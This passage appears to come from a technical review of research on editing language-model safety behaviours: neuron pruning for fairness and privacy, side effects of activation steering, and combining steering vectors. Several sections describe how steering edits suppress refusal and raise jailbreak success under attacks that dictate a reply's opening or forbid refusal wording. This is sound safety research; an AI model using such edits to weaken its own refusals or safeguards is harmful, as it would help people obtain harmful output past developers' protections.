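| Vicuna-7B | 55.0 / 37.6 | 40.5 / 53.0 | 57.8 / 44.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 73.9 / 75.0 | 54.8 / 67.6 | 77.5 / 84.3 |

Fine-tuning improved privacy more than SPIN did in Mistral and Vicuna, but it lowered fairness by 7 to 19 points across the four models. Qian and colleagues attribute this to a conflict over shared neurons. However, half of the training data was meant to improve fairness, and in Llama-2 both scores fell. Poor training examples, or a general weakening of the model's earlier safety training, could produce the same result.

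SPIN uses a set of fairness examples and a set of privacy examples, each containing requests and replies. For each set, it gives every weight an importance score, the size of the weight multiplied by its gradient. It finds the weights that are among the highest-scoring for both fairness and privacy, and sets them to zero unless they also matter for general instructions. Qian and colleagues call these individual weights neurons, but a neuron in the usual sense has thousands of weights.

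In Qwen2-7B, performance improved slightly as the share of weights on each list rose to one in a million, then declined as it rose further. At one in a million, each list has only about 7,000 of the model's 7 billion weights, and the overlap is smaller still. Deleting shared weights only from the attention layers had almost no effect, so the important ones are probably in the MLPs. General abilities hardly changed. Qwen2-7B's average on six benchmarks went from 53.9 to 54.5 percent.

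### Why deletion could help

Qian and colleagues offer an argument from information theory for why removing weights that matter for two behaviors should improve both. If the fairness and privacy representations have a common part, removing it reduces their mutual information, which is how much can be learned about one from the other. Their estimates of mutual information in the last layer fell in all four models.

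But lower mutual information doesn't imply better behavior. If all the activations in the last layer were zero, the two representations would share no information, but the model would be useless. The argument explains how deletion could separate the two behaviors, but not why both should improve.

The importance score doesn't explain the improvement either, because it ignores the sign of the effect. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of 0.2 for the error on appropriate replies. Deleting the weight should reduce that error by about 0.1. If the gradient were −0.2, deleting it should increase the error by about 0.1. The score is the same in both cases, so SPIN can delete weights that reduce the error as well as weights that increase it. For fairness and privacy both to improve, the deleted weights must, on balance, have been increasing the error.

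A likely explanation is that these weights help the models comply with sensitive requests. After the deletion, the models used phrases like "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often in response to both kinds of request. They also talked more about diversity and respect for people's privacy. Eswar and colleagues got a similar effect by zeroing rows of weights that promoted compliance.

This explanation also fits the surprising finding that SPIN improved both behaviors even when its examples contained biased replies or replies that violated someone's privacy. Fine-tuning on such examples would teach the model to imitate them, but SPIN uses them only to find weights that are important in sensitive conversations. Deleting those weights may make the model more cautious regardless of what the replies contained.

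If so, SPIN mainly strengthens something that fairness and privacy have in common. Declining to give out a stranger's address protects privacy, and declining to write a racist joke counts as fair, so the two behaviors don't conflict on these tests, though they might on other requests. For example, answering whether a company pays women less than men requires using information about people, and a model that has become generally cautious may not answer.

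Random deletion did not improve both behaviors, so the choice of weights matters. Two other selection methods, which do not use gradients, improved both but by less. A useful control would be to delete an equal number of weights that are important for fairness alone or privacy alone. If that worked just as well, the overlap between the two lists would not be the reason for SPIN's success.

### If most neurons have one main job

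The late-2026 research on single-purpose neurons makes these large overlaps harder to explain, because it suggests that neurons don't usually do several unrelated things, which would have explained why the same neuron is behind two behaviors. According to Cammarata, 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job. Most of the others have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the rest.

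A neuron with one narrow function can still be used in several behaviors, much as the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe is used for two unrelated topics. Some of the top safety neurons are associated with conjunctions and closing brackets, which is consistent with this.

Evidence about what training changes also supports this. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about safety training. When they patched the safety neurons in the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no instruction training, its cost score fell from 2.2 to −7.2.

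The number of shared neurons also depends on how researchers count them. Cammarata counts a neuron's two poles separately, while Chen and colleagues' change score combines them. If harmlessness training mostly changed a neuron's negative activations and helpfulness training mostly changed its positive ones, Chen and colleagues would count one shared neuron, while Cammarata would count two separate poles.

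How a developer might fix the overlap depends on its cause. If a shared neuron has two unrelated functions, breaking it into finer units, such as SAE features, could let an edit change one function without the other. If both behaviors use the same function, finer units won't help, and the developer would have to edit some other component or make the edit apply only to certain prompts.

Model size may matter too. Cammarata trained versions of an image network at different sizes. A single neuron in a small version covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific kinds. If language models develop in the same way, a small model might have one neuron for all sensitive requests, while a large one has separate neurons for personal data and ethnic stereotypes. Overlap would then shrink as models grow. The drawback of joint training disappears in larger SmolLM2 models, which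 is consistent with this, but the GPT-2 results are not.

Other researchers doubt that the evidence supports such a broad claim about neurons. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) questions how far the findings depend on the prompts studied. A neuron that seems to do one thing in ordinary text might do another under the manipulative prompts that matter for pressure refusal.

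Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the count includes. Weak activations matter especially for safety neurons, because most of the 20,000 in Llama-2-7B had change scores below 0.1. A neuron could have one clear job when strongly active and still contribute to several behaviors through small changes, which would add up across thousands of neurons.

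Researchers could test this by examining what the 15,000 shared neurons write to the residual stream. If many promote the opening words of refusals or direct answers, helpfulness and harmlessness probably both affect the decision whether to answer. If most promote ordinary words, the overlap may reflect how preference training changes a model's style more than a conflict between the two goals.

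## How an edit to one behavior changes others

Researchers have mainly used steering to measure how common and how large side effects are, because they can switch a steering vector on and off without retraining the model.

### How far side effects spread

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two of the methods erase a direction from the activations, and three add one. Each edit had one of five goals: to suppress refusal, to reduce statements that contradict a supplied text, to reduce statements with no support anywhere, to reduce agreement with toxic claims, or to reduce stereotyping. The researchers then measured each edited model on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety. (The first version of the study, from 2025, covered seven.)

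The experiments measured sycophancy but did not steer it, so the results show how other edits affect sycophancy, but not how editing sycophancy affects other behaviors. The experiments also left out edits that strengthen refusal, because earlier work had found that adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse everything.

Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

entanglement = √(average of (score with edit − score without edit)²)

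where the average covers every dataset outside the edited area. Suppose an edit changes one of 16 datasets by 40 points and leaves the other 15 alone. Its entanglement is 10 points, the same as for an edit that changes all 16 by 10 points. Squaring also removes the sign, so improvements count as side effects too.

Siu and colleagues measure the intended effect by dividing each change by the room left for improvement. They don't do this for side effects, because a rise from 99 to 100 percent would then count as much as a rise from 0 to 100.

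Social behaviors worsened the most, by up to 76 percent, while reasoning hardly changed. These social behaviors include sycophancy, favoring particular brands, prolonging conversations, and models describing themselves in human terms. Suppressing refusal often harmed commonsense moral judgment, by up to 26 percent. Edits to reduce hallucination also shifted political opinions, with results ranging from 25 percent to the right to 28 percent to the left, depending on the model.

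Part of the contrast between social behaviors and reasoning may come from how they are tested. The model answers each reasoning question with a single letter, while a judge model rates its free-text replies for the social behaviors, and free text can change in many more ways.

The side effects also depended on how the researchers built the edit. They used two methods to make Llama-3.1-8B produce fewer unsupported statements. Adding the main axis of variation in the activations also made the model contradict supplied texts less often, while adding a difference between means, computed from multiple-choice prompts, made it contradict them more often. A developer therefore has to test each truthfulness vector for side effects.

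To limit side effects, Siu and colleagues discarded any candidate edit that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. In the 2025 version of the study, removing this filter often more than doubled the entanglement.

That version also tested conditional steering, which applies an edit only when the activations on a prompt are similar enough to a reference vector. It suppressed refusal as effectively as unfiltered steering, with side effects closer to those of filtered edits, but it worked poorly for bias. In Qwen-2.5-7B, reducing stereotyping could increase agreement with toxic claims, and bias edits made the model much worse at detecting contradictions within a supplied text.

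This probably happened because prompts about bias resemble the ordinary instructions the researchers used to set the similarity threshold, so the edit switched on too often. A sycophancy edit could have the same problem, since a message containing a user's mistaken claim can look much like any other.

### Side effects among 67 behaviors

Many of these side effects may be the same effect counted more than once. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built a matrix of how steering one behavior changes others, covering 67 behaviors from help with code to the handling of risky requests. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, they found vectors that reliably changed the target behavior for 47 to 52 behaviors per model. They applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors.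 Each entry in the matrix is the average slope of one behavior's score against the steering strength of one vector.

Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs showed a significant effect, so steering one behavior typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Some edits were much more selective than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward taking initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed nine.

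A single pattern accounted for about 64 percent of the variance in each matrix. In this pattern, edits made replies more elaborate or more terse, and behaviors such as initiative and depth of explanation changed too. Reply length alone explained at most 19 percent of the effects. When the researchers removed the main pattern, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged, so elaboration doesn't explain all of them.

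Elaboration could also explain part of the link between truthfulness edits and weaker refusal, so a vector for elaboration would be a useful control in those experiments.

### The refusal direction as a route

An edit can also change refusal more directly, by pushing activations along the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested this with nine vectors in each of six models. The vectors represented traits such as sycophancy, hallucination, openness and self-awareness. For each vector, the researchers measured how fast the attack success rate (ASR) changed with steering strength:

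ASR slope = [ASR at strength 1.5 − ASR at strength −1.5] / 3

For each model, they then fitted a straight line predicting this slope from the vector's cosine with the refusal direction. The table shows R², the share of the variance in the slopes that the cosine explains. Its three columns cover plain harmful requests, an attack that dictates how the reply begins, and an attack that forbids the usual wording of refusals.

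| Model | Plain request | Dictated opening | Forbidden wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

In the middle column, which is the paper's main result, the cosine explains at least 85 percent of the variance in five models and almost none in Qwen 3B. The other columns suggest that Qwen 3B isn't a general exception, since the cosine works well for that model under the other attack. All these figures are rough because each model has only nine vectors. For example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.85 in Qwen 7B runs from about 0.43 to 0.97.

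The fitted line for Qwen 7B with a dictated opening predicts that a vector with a cosine of −0.1 raises the ASR by 12.5 points more per unit of strength than a perpendicular vector does. The figure is 3.7 points for Llama 7B and 19.3 for Qwen 32B. The paper concludes that larger models are more sensitive to alignment with the refusal direction. But cosine doesn't measure length, so the lines could also be steeper because the vectors were longer in the larger models.

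Subtracting the vectors roughly reversed their effects. Since sycophancy vectors point against the refusal direction, subtracting one to reduce sycophancy should also make attacks succeed less often. This benefit would probably be small on plain requests and larger under attack, as it was in the training experiment on the two larger Qwen3.5 models.

However, in the Qwen2.5 models from the steering study, a vector aligned with the refusal direction sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, and a vector pointing against it reduced them. Subtracting a sycophancy vector could therefore cause more unnecessary refusals along with the gain in safety.

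The study provides less evidence about truthfulness. The researchers tested three of the vectors on TriviaQA, and accuracy changed by at most 3.7 points in Llama 7B and 1.1 in Gemma 7B. In all four Qwen models, it stayed the same to a tenth of a point, even though accuracy on another test, MMLU, changed. Such close agreement between scores is surprising and may mean the steering was not active during the TriviaQA test.

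### What removing the refusal component repairs

If the refusal direction carries the side effect, removing it from the steering vector should help. For a vector v and a refusal direction r̂ of length one, the corrected vector is

v⊥ = v − (v · r̂) r̂

Removing the refusal component from a vector leaves most of the vector intact. A vector with a cosine of −0.2 to the refusal direction keeps 98 percent of its length. Unlike erasing refusal from the activations, this correction doesn't alter the model's own refusal signal.

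In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, correcting for the refusal component reduced the average change in attack success rate by 15 to 25 percent in the five larger models and by 11 percent in Qwen 3B. In Qwen 14B under the dictated-opening attack, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points. The refusal component therefore causes some of the side effect, but most of it remained after the correction.

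The cosine explains 85 percent of the variance in the regression, yet removing the matching component repairs only a fifth of the damage. These results can both hold if the cosine is also correlated with something else in the vector. Suppose every vector has three units along a second safety-related direction for each unit along r̂, and both directions affect refusal equally per unit. The component along r̂ would then predict the total effect perfectly, but removing it would eliminate only a quarter of that effect.

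The paper suggests a similar explanation, that refusal takes up more than one direction, and adds that later layers may restore the component that the correction removed. Noise could also account for part of the remainder. Each ASR came from a single run on 100 harmful requests, and the reported figure is an average of absolute changes, which stays above zero even when the changes are random.

*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that steering vectors for sycophancy, short-sighted reward seeking and even conciseness raised the average attack success rate in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing one direction from each vector reduced this increase while preserving or strengthening the intended effect. For the conciseness vector, removing more directions made the model no safer and sometimes weakened the steering slightly.

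In a preliminary test, *Steering Externalities* added harmful prompts to the harmless instructions used to compute a compliance vector, instead of correcting the finished vector. The new vector weakened refusal less than the original and was still useful on harmless requests.

### A conflicting result

Ong and colleagues also found no positive correlation between each vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. Across all pairs of behaviors, the ordinary cosine explained at most 19 percent of the variance in side effects, and the best of several modified versions explained 23 percent.

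Both studies included Qwen2.5-7B, so a difference in models can't fully explain the conflict. A more likely explanation is that the studies measured refusal on different prompts. Ong and colleagues pooled six sets of prompts, only one of which contained borderline-harmful requests, so refusal had little opportunity to change. The ASR study used only harmful requests, some with attacks that brought the models closer to complying. The teams also steered the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B at different layers, one at layer 13 and the other at layer 19.

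A clearly negative cosine between a vector and the refusal direction is still a reason for developers to test the vector on harmful requests, though a cosine near zero does not justify skipping the test.

### Why a side effect can run one way

Steering a model toward one behavior can affect a second behavior differently than steering toward the second affects the first. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, Ong and colleagues found that 18 to 26 percent had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A symmetric measure such as cosine similarity gives only one value for each pair, so it can't predict both effects.

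Sharma and colleagues propose that the asymmetry depends on how close each behavior lies to the model's decision. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For refusal, the decision is the choice between "REFUSE" and "COMPLY", which gives their refusal score. They pooled the activation differences from all categories of request and found the main directions of variation. They then defined the decision subspace as the two of these directions that correlated most strongly with the score.

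Two kinds of refusal could look alike merely because both end in a refusal. To prevent this, the researchers removed the decision subspace before measuring how much the subspaces for different kinds of refusal overlap:

Δ⊥ = Δ(I − VVᵀ)

Each row of Δ is the difference in activations between two matched prompts, and the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the decision subspace. Removing this subspace from Δ lowered the average overlap from 0.83 to 0.67 in Llama-3-8B. It slightly raised the overlap in Gemma-2-9B, from 0.25 to 0.27, and in Mistral-7B, from 0.30 to 0.33, so the shared decision had not been inflating the average in those two models.

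To test how an edit to one category of request affects the others, researchers erased that category's original subspace, which still included the decision component, and measured the refusal score for every category. In Gemma-2-9B, erasing the subspace for requests that break platform policies lowered the refusal score on plainly harmful requests by 6.71. Erasing the subspace for harmful requests lowered the score on policy-breaking requests by only 0.21.

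An example with three coordinates, x, y and z, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model refuses whenever x is high. The subspace for one kind of request spans x and y, and the subspace for another spans y and z. Their overlap is 0.5 in either order. Erasing the xy-subspace removes x, so the model stops refusing both kinds of request, but it still refuses both after the yz-subspace is erased because x is unchanged.

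Sharma and colleagues report that strong side effects occur mainly when the two behaviors' subspaces overlap and the edited behavior's subspace lies at a small angle to the decision subspace. Their tables support this only weakly. The table below gives the smallest angle between each category's subspace and the decision subspace, eight layers from the output. It also gives the effect of erasing each category's subspace, measured as the average change in the refusal score for the other four categories.

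| Subspace erased | Gemma-2-9B: angle | Gemma-2-9B: effect | Mistral-7B: angle | Mistral-7B: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against policy | 49° | −7.8 | 65° | −15.2 |
| Copyright | 37° | +3.2 | 72° | −1.5 |
| Deceptive | 75° | −7.4 | 35° | −0.5 |
| Harmful | 57° | −0.3 | 73° | −0.2 |
| Sexual content | 80° | +0.8 | 56° | −16.8 |

In Mistral, the subspace closest to the decision had almost no effect on the other categories. In Gemma, one of the two strongest effects came from a subspace at 75 degrees. An appendix reports that wider angles accompanied stronger effects in several of the larger models, which is the opposite of the main finding.

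Overlap doesn't predict the size of side effects well either. Across the last 12 layers, it explained about 18 percent of the variance in Llama-3-8B and less than 5 percent in Gemma and Mistral. When the researchers erased the sexual-content subspace in Mistral, scores in the other four categories all fell by similar amounts (16.2 to 17.7), although their overlap with that subspace ranged from 0.12 to 0.41.

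A simpler explanation fits these results better. Some subspaces contain a direction that every refusal depends on, so erasing that direction weakens all refusals, as erasing x does in the three-coordinate example. The two subspaces in that example also share y, but the side effect would be the same if they shared nothing. The asymmetry is well supported, but the proposed way of predicting it is not.

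Sharma and colleagues found similar asymmetries within sycophancy, which they divided into opinions and four factual topics. In Gemma-2-9B, the subspaces for math and science overlapped by 0.84. Erasing the math subspace lowered sycophancy on science questions by 3.15 on their log-probability scale, but erasing the science subspace raised sycophancy on math questions by 0.25. Erasing the opinion subspace lowered sycophancy on each of the four factual topics by 7.1 to 7.8. An edit against opinion sycophancy may therefore also reduce factual sycophancy in this model, even if an edit against sycophancy on one factual topic has little effect on another.

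All these pairs lie within refusal or within sycophancy. The experiments didn't measure sycophancy after erasing a refusal subspace, and they didn't cover honesty, which limits what the developer with three edits can conclude from them. Every kind of refusal in the study ends in the same choice between "REFUSE" and "COMPLY", so an edit that changes this choice will affect them all. A model doesn't necessarily make that choice when it corrects a false claim.

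### Different directions with the same effect

Side effects are also hard to predict because very different directions can have the same effect. Joad and colleagues found this with their 11 refusal directions. They tested each one on 200 prompts, half of them harmful, chosen so that the unedited model refused exactly half of each group. Adding any of the directions at the strongest setting made Gemma-2-9B refuse 98 to 100 percent of the harmful prompts and 88 to 100 percent of the harmless ones.

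When steering is this strong, the directions' effects can differ only slightly. Weaker steering gives better evidence, and there every direction raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The directions for requests that were incomplete or impossible to answer took effect more gradually than the safety directions.

Two perpendicular directions can have the same effect if later layers respond to a third direction that overlaps both. Suppose x and y are the amounts of activation along the two directions, and later layers make the model refuse in proportion to x + y. Adding one unit of x then has the same effect on refusal as adding one unit of y. The two edits still differ in x − y, which doesn't affect the choice to refuse but could affect something else, such as the wording. This fits the differences in style between the 11 directions, one of which made the model stress that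 it wasn't human, while others produced moral objections or short expressions of confusion.

The overlap in SAE features also supports the idea of a common mechanism. For each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features that best separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. At layer 9, the lists contained only about 1,400 different features, and about 590 of these were on every list. The small total could mean that few features are active at the token they examined. But if they had drawn each list at random from those 1,400 features, only about 35 would have been on all 11.

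The direction for questions with no determinate answer also affected refusal in general. Adding it at full strength raised Gemma's refusal rate on the harmless prompts from 50 to 90 percent. A developer who used such a direction to make a model admit ignorance would need to keep it weak or apply it only to certain prompts.

Erasing directions had less uniform effects than adding them. Llama-3.1-8B refused 50 percent of harmful prompts before the edits and between 35 and 64 percent after the researchers erased a direction. The researchers suggest that the model has redundant ways to refuse. If so, adding almost any of these directions will increase refusal, but erasing one may leave refusal largely intact.

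### Forecasting side effects

A useful forecast therefore has to account for what later layers do with an edit. Ong and colleagues made such a forecast without steering the model. They used ordinary text to learn a map from activations at the layer they planned to edit to activations four or five layers later. They then passed each steering vector through this map and used a linear probe for each of the other behaviors to predict whether the vector would strengthen or weaken that behavior.

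The forecast correctly predicted the sign of 68 to 78 percent of the effects it flagged. It treats the edited and the affected behavior differently, so unlike a cosine, it can predict effects of opposite sign when the two behaviors swap roles. It can also predict effects on behaviors that no vector reliably steers, because the affected behavior needs only a probe.

Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depended mainly on the behavior it affected. In the refusal experiments by Sharma and colleagues, it depended mainly on which subspace they erased. The choice of behaviors probably explains the difference. Ong and colleagues measured 67 very different behaviors, some much easier to change than others, while Sharma and colleagues measured the same behavior, refusal, in every category.

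Even the best of these forecasts is wrong about the direction of more than one in five of the effects it flags, so developers can use it to decide what to test first but not as a substitute for the tests. *Steering Externalities* recommends attacking the steered model before release and repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, its strength or the edited layers change.

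## Adding several steering vectors at once

A developer with one steering vector each for honesty, refusal and sycophancy could simply add all three while the model runs. For an activation h, vectors vᵢ and strengths αᵢ, the edited activation is

h′ = h + Σ αᵢvᵢ

Adding several steering vectors at once requires no further training, and the developer can change the strength of any vector at any time. But some behaviors may not change by the intended amount, because the result depends on the angles between the vectors, their lengths and the size of the total shift.

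### What goes wrong in a sum

Adding two vectors of length one with cosine c, each at strength 1, moves the activation by 1 + c along each vector, with 1 coming from that vector and c from the other. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured such cosines for vectors that change the tone of Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 14, the vectors for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine of −0.45. They partly cancel, so adding both this way moves the activation only 0.55 along each. The casual and empathetic vectors had a cosine of 0.46. The part they share counts twice, so adding both moves the activation 1.46 along each.

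A long vector can also dominate a short one. At layer 7 of the same model, the longest vector in a set for personality traits was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If two vectors with that ratio had a cosine of −0.45, the shift along the shorter one, in units of its own length, would be

1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26

The model would then move away from the behavior that the shorter vector is supposed to strengthen. Scaling all vectors to the same length prevents this, but vectors of equal length can differ in their effect on behavior. The developer therefore still has to tune the strengths, and changing the strength of one vector changes how well the other vectors work.

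Even vectors that don't conflict can push activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. Three perpendicular vectors of length one produce a shift of length about 1.7, and three that point the same way produce a shift of length 3. *GEMS* (2026) attributes the collapse of a small Qwen model steered with several vectors at once to two independent causes: the directions interfere with each other, and the activations leave their usual distribution. Making the vectors perpendicular would address only the interference. Averaging them avoids large shifts, as *SYNC* (2026) notes, but also weakens each one.

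Adding several steering vectors sometimes makes a model incoherent before it shows the intended behavior. Ghasemi and colleagues added pairs of trait vectors to Qwen-2.5-7B at increasing strengths. A judge model rated the coherence of the replies 90.1 out of 100 at half the standard strength, 45.8 at the standard strength, and 6.0 at double the standard strength. The trait score never rose above 2.16 out of 10, compared with 2.13 at strength zero.

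### Five behaviors in Llama 2

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran an early test of combined vectors in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They made vectors for agreeableness, short-sightedness, wealth seeking, anti-immigration views and political sycophancy in Llama 2 7B Chat, then counted how often the model chose the matching answer to two-choice questions.

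First they merged the five vectors into one and injected it at layer 15. They tried both a sum and a mean, with and without tuning each vector's strength individually, and both added and subtracted the result. Only short-sightedness still changed substantially in the intended direction. Adding the merged vector generally lowered the score for anti-immigration views, and subtracting it raised the score.

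Injecting the vectors separately, one in each layer from 11 to 15, worked better. The effects on short-sightedness and wealth seeking were about as strong as when each vector was used alone, while the effects on agreeableness and anti-immigration views were smaller and less stable. The model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

Averaging five vectors leaves each at a fifth of its strength, which partly explains the first failure but not the reversed effects. The experiment also can't show whether a sycophancy edit still works when combined with others, because the sycophancy vector had a negligible effect even alone. And every run pushed all five behaviors up or all five down, whereas our developer wants more honesty and refusal but less sycophancy.

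### Two writing styles at once

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested vectors for 36 writing styles, such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions and emojis. They combined two at a time in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B using four methods:

- **Perpendicular:** subtract from the second vector its component along the first, then add both.
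- **Separate layers:** add each vector at the layer where it works best alone.
- **Tuned mean:** average the two vectors at their tuned strengths.
- **Equal length:** scale both vectors to length one, average them and apply one shared strength.

A judge model scored the style and coherence of each reply from 0 to 100. The change column compares the style score with the score for the same styles steered alone.

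| Model | Method | Style score | Change | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perpendicular | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 |
| | Separate layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| | Tuned mean | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 |
| | Equal length, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 |
| | Equal length, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama | Perpendicular | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| | Separate layers | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
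| | Tuned mean | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| | Equal length, layer 16 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| | Equal length, layer 20 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

The smallest loss was 15.7 points, or about 22 percent of the single-vector score, and the output in that case had poor coherence. Making the vectors perpendicular didn't prevent the loss, but the researchers did this only for pairs that worked best at the same layer and used separate layers for the rest. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the requested styles in emails and summaries.

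Subbiah and colleagues tuned each vector's strength to give the highest style score while keeping average coherence at 75 or above, which made adding two vectors a hard test. One vector at that strength may already disturb the model almost as much as it can tolerate, so adding a second at full strength could make the text incoherent even if the two styles don't conflict. Averaging the vectors avoids this by halving each one, but it also weakens each style.

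### When addition works

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They steered two Llama and two Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, toward another language, toward shorter replies and toward answering harmful requests. They scaled each vector to length one and chose its layer and strength by testing that vector alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, they added the language vector at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14.

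The score was a harmonic mean of success on each attribute and the relevance of the reply, so failing on one attribute lowered the score sharply. Steering for both language and suppressed refusal beat written instructions on average in all four models. Steering for language and brevity generally did worse than instructions, but steering for all three attributes did better.

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may have to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. The language and refusal-suppression vectors were close to perpendicular at every depth, while the language and brevity vectors had a slightly positive cosine similarity in late layers. But the researchers injected the vectors in early and middle layers, where that overlap was absent.

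The choice of baseline may explain the pattern better. The models often refused harmful requests even when the prompt told them not to, so instructions were a weak baseline for any combination that included suppressing refusal. An instruction to be brief is presumably much easier to follow.

The choice of baseline also explains some of the disagreement with the writing-style study. Kang and colleagues compared combined vectors with written instructions, while Subbiah and colleagues compared them with single vectors. A combined vector could do better than written instructions but worse than a single vector. The two studies also combined different attributes. A model can answer a harmful request in German without much conflict between the two goals, but two writing styles call for different wording in the same sentences.

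Some of the same researchers later got much worse results from addition. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) combined nine languages with seven behaviors, each steered in both directions, in nine models. Plain addition scored 49.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 72.4 for written instructions. In two Llama models, average accuracy on four knowledge tests fell from 70.7 percent to 62.3 percent with one vector and 41.6 percent with two.

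This version differed mainly by adding every vector at every layer. The residual stream keeps what each layer adds, so the shifts accumulate. Reports that addition works and reports that it fails can therefore both be accurate, because they describe different edits. The evidence favors injecting each vector at one well-chosen layer and retuning the strengths for the combination.

Gurgurov and colleagues avoid fixed strengths by training a gate for each vector in each layer:

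α = w · h + b

The gate sets the strength α based on the current activation h and leaves the steering vector unchanged. Training changes only the gate's parameters, w and b. When several gates were combined, those trained together scored 82.5, compared with 64.8 for those trained separately. With the jointly trained gates, accuracy on the knowledge tests was 63.9 percent, and much of the damage from steering disappeared.

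Training only the second gate, with the first in place and held fixed, scored 78.3. A developer could use this method to add an edit without changing one that has already passed its tests, though they would still need to retest the first behavior. However, each new combination needs its own training, with example replies that show all the desired attributes.

### Rotating instead of adding

ORBIT, the method from Ghasemi and colleagues, limits the size of the shift by rotating activations. It represents each trait with a plane, spanned by the usual difference between means and the main direction of the remaining variation. It then merges the planes into one subspace. At each token, every trait gets a gate

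gᵢ = max(0, −h · vᵢ)

where vᵢ is the trait's vector at length one. The gate is zero if the activation already points toward the trait. ORBIT adds up the vectors weighted by their gates to get a target direction. It turns the part of the activation inside the subspace toward that target, keeping its length, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Suppose two traits have perpendicular vectors and the activation's components along them are −3 and −4. The gates are 3 and 4, so the target direction is (0.6, 0.8). The part of the activation inside the subspace has length 5, so it becomes (3, 4). Both components change from negative to positive, and the activation's length stays the same.

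But rotation can't remove a conflict between traits. With equal gates and a cosine of −0.45, the target has a component of only 0.52 along each vector, compared with 0.71 for perpendicular vectors. Rotation also does little when the activation has almost no component in the subspace, so ORBIT has an optional boost that adds a gated shift afterward.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested combinations of deception, evil, humor, empathy and sycophancy. The table shows average trait scores out of 10.

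| Model | Traits combined | Unsteered | Addition | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| | 3 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 | 1.66 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| | 3 | 1.79 | 1.84 | 3.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 1.69 | 2.27 | 3.36 |
| | 3 | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 |

Coherence stayed between 88 and 90 with ORBIT and between 84 and 89 with addition. With two conversational tones, ORBIT's advantage over addition was only 0.2 to 0.4 points. With three, ORBIT scored slightly below addition in two of the three models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest of the three tones got about a point worse under both methods.

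Most of the gain on traits seems to come from the boost. In a separate test on pairs of traits in Qwen, the unsteered model scored 2.13, rotation alone 2.43, and rotation with the standard boost 3.51. Doubling the boost cut coherence from 82.2 to 56.6. The boost is a gated form of addition. ORBIT also edits every layer, while the addition baseline edits one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rotation.

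ORBIT did no better than addition when Gurgurov and colleagues tested it on combinations of language and behavior. It scored 48.2, while adding the vectors at every layer scored 49.6. ORBIT's advantage may therefore be limited to certain traits or test conditions.

### Less sycophancy, more warmth

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat warmer and less sycophantic, as a therapy chatbot should be. They report all four conditions needed to calculate an interaction, which most of these experiments do not.

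| Edit | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
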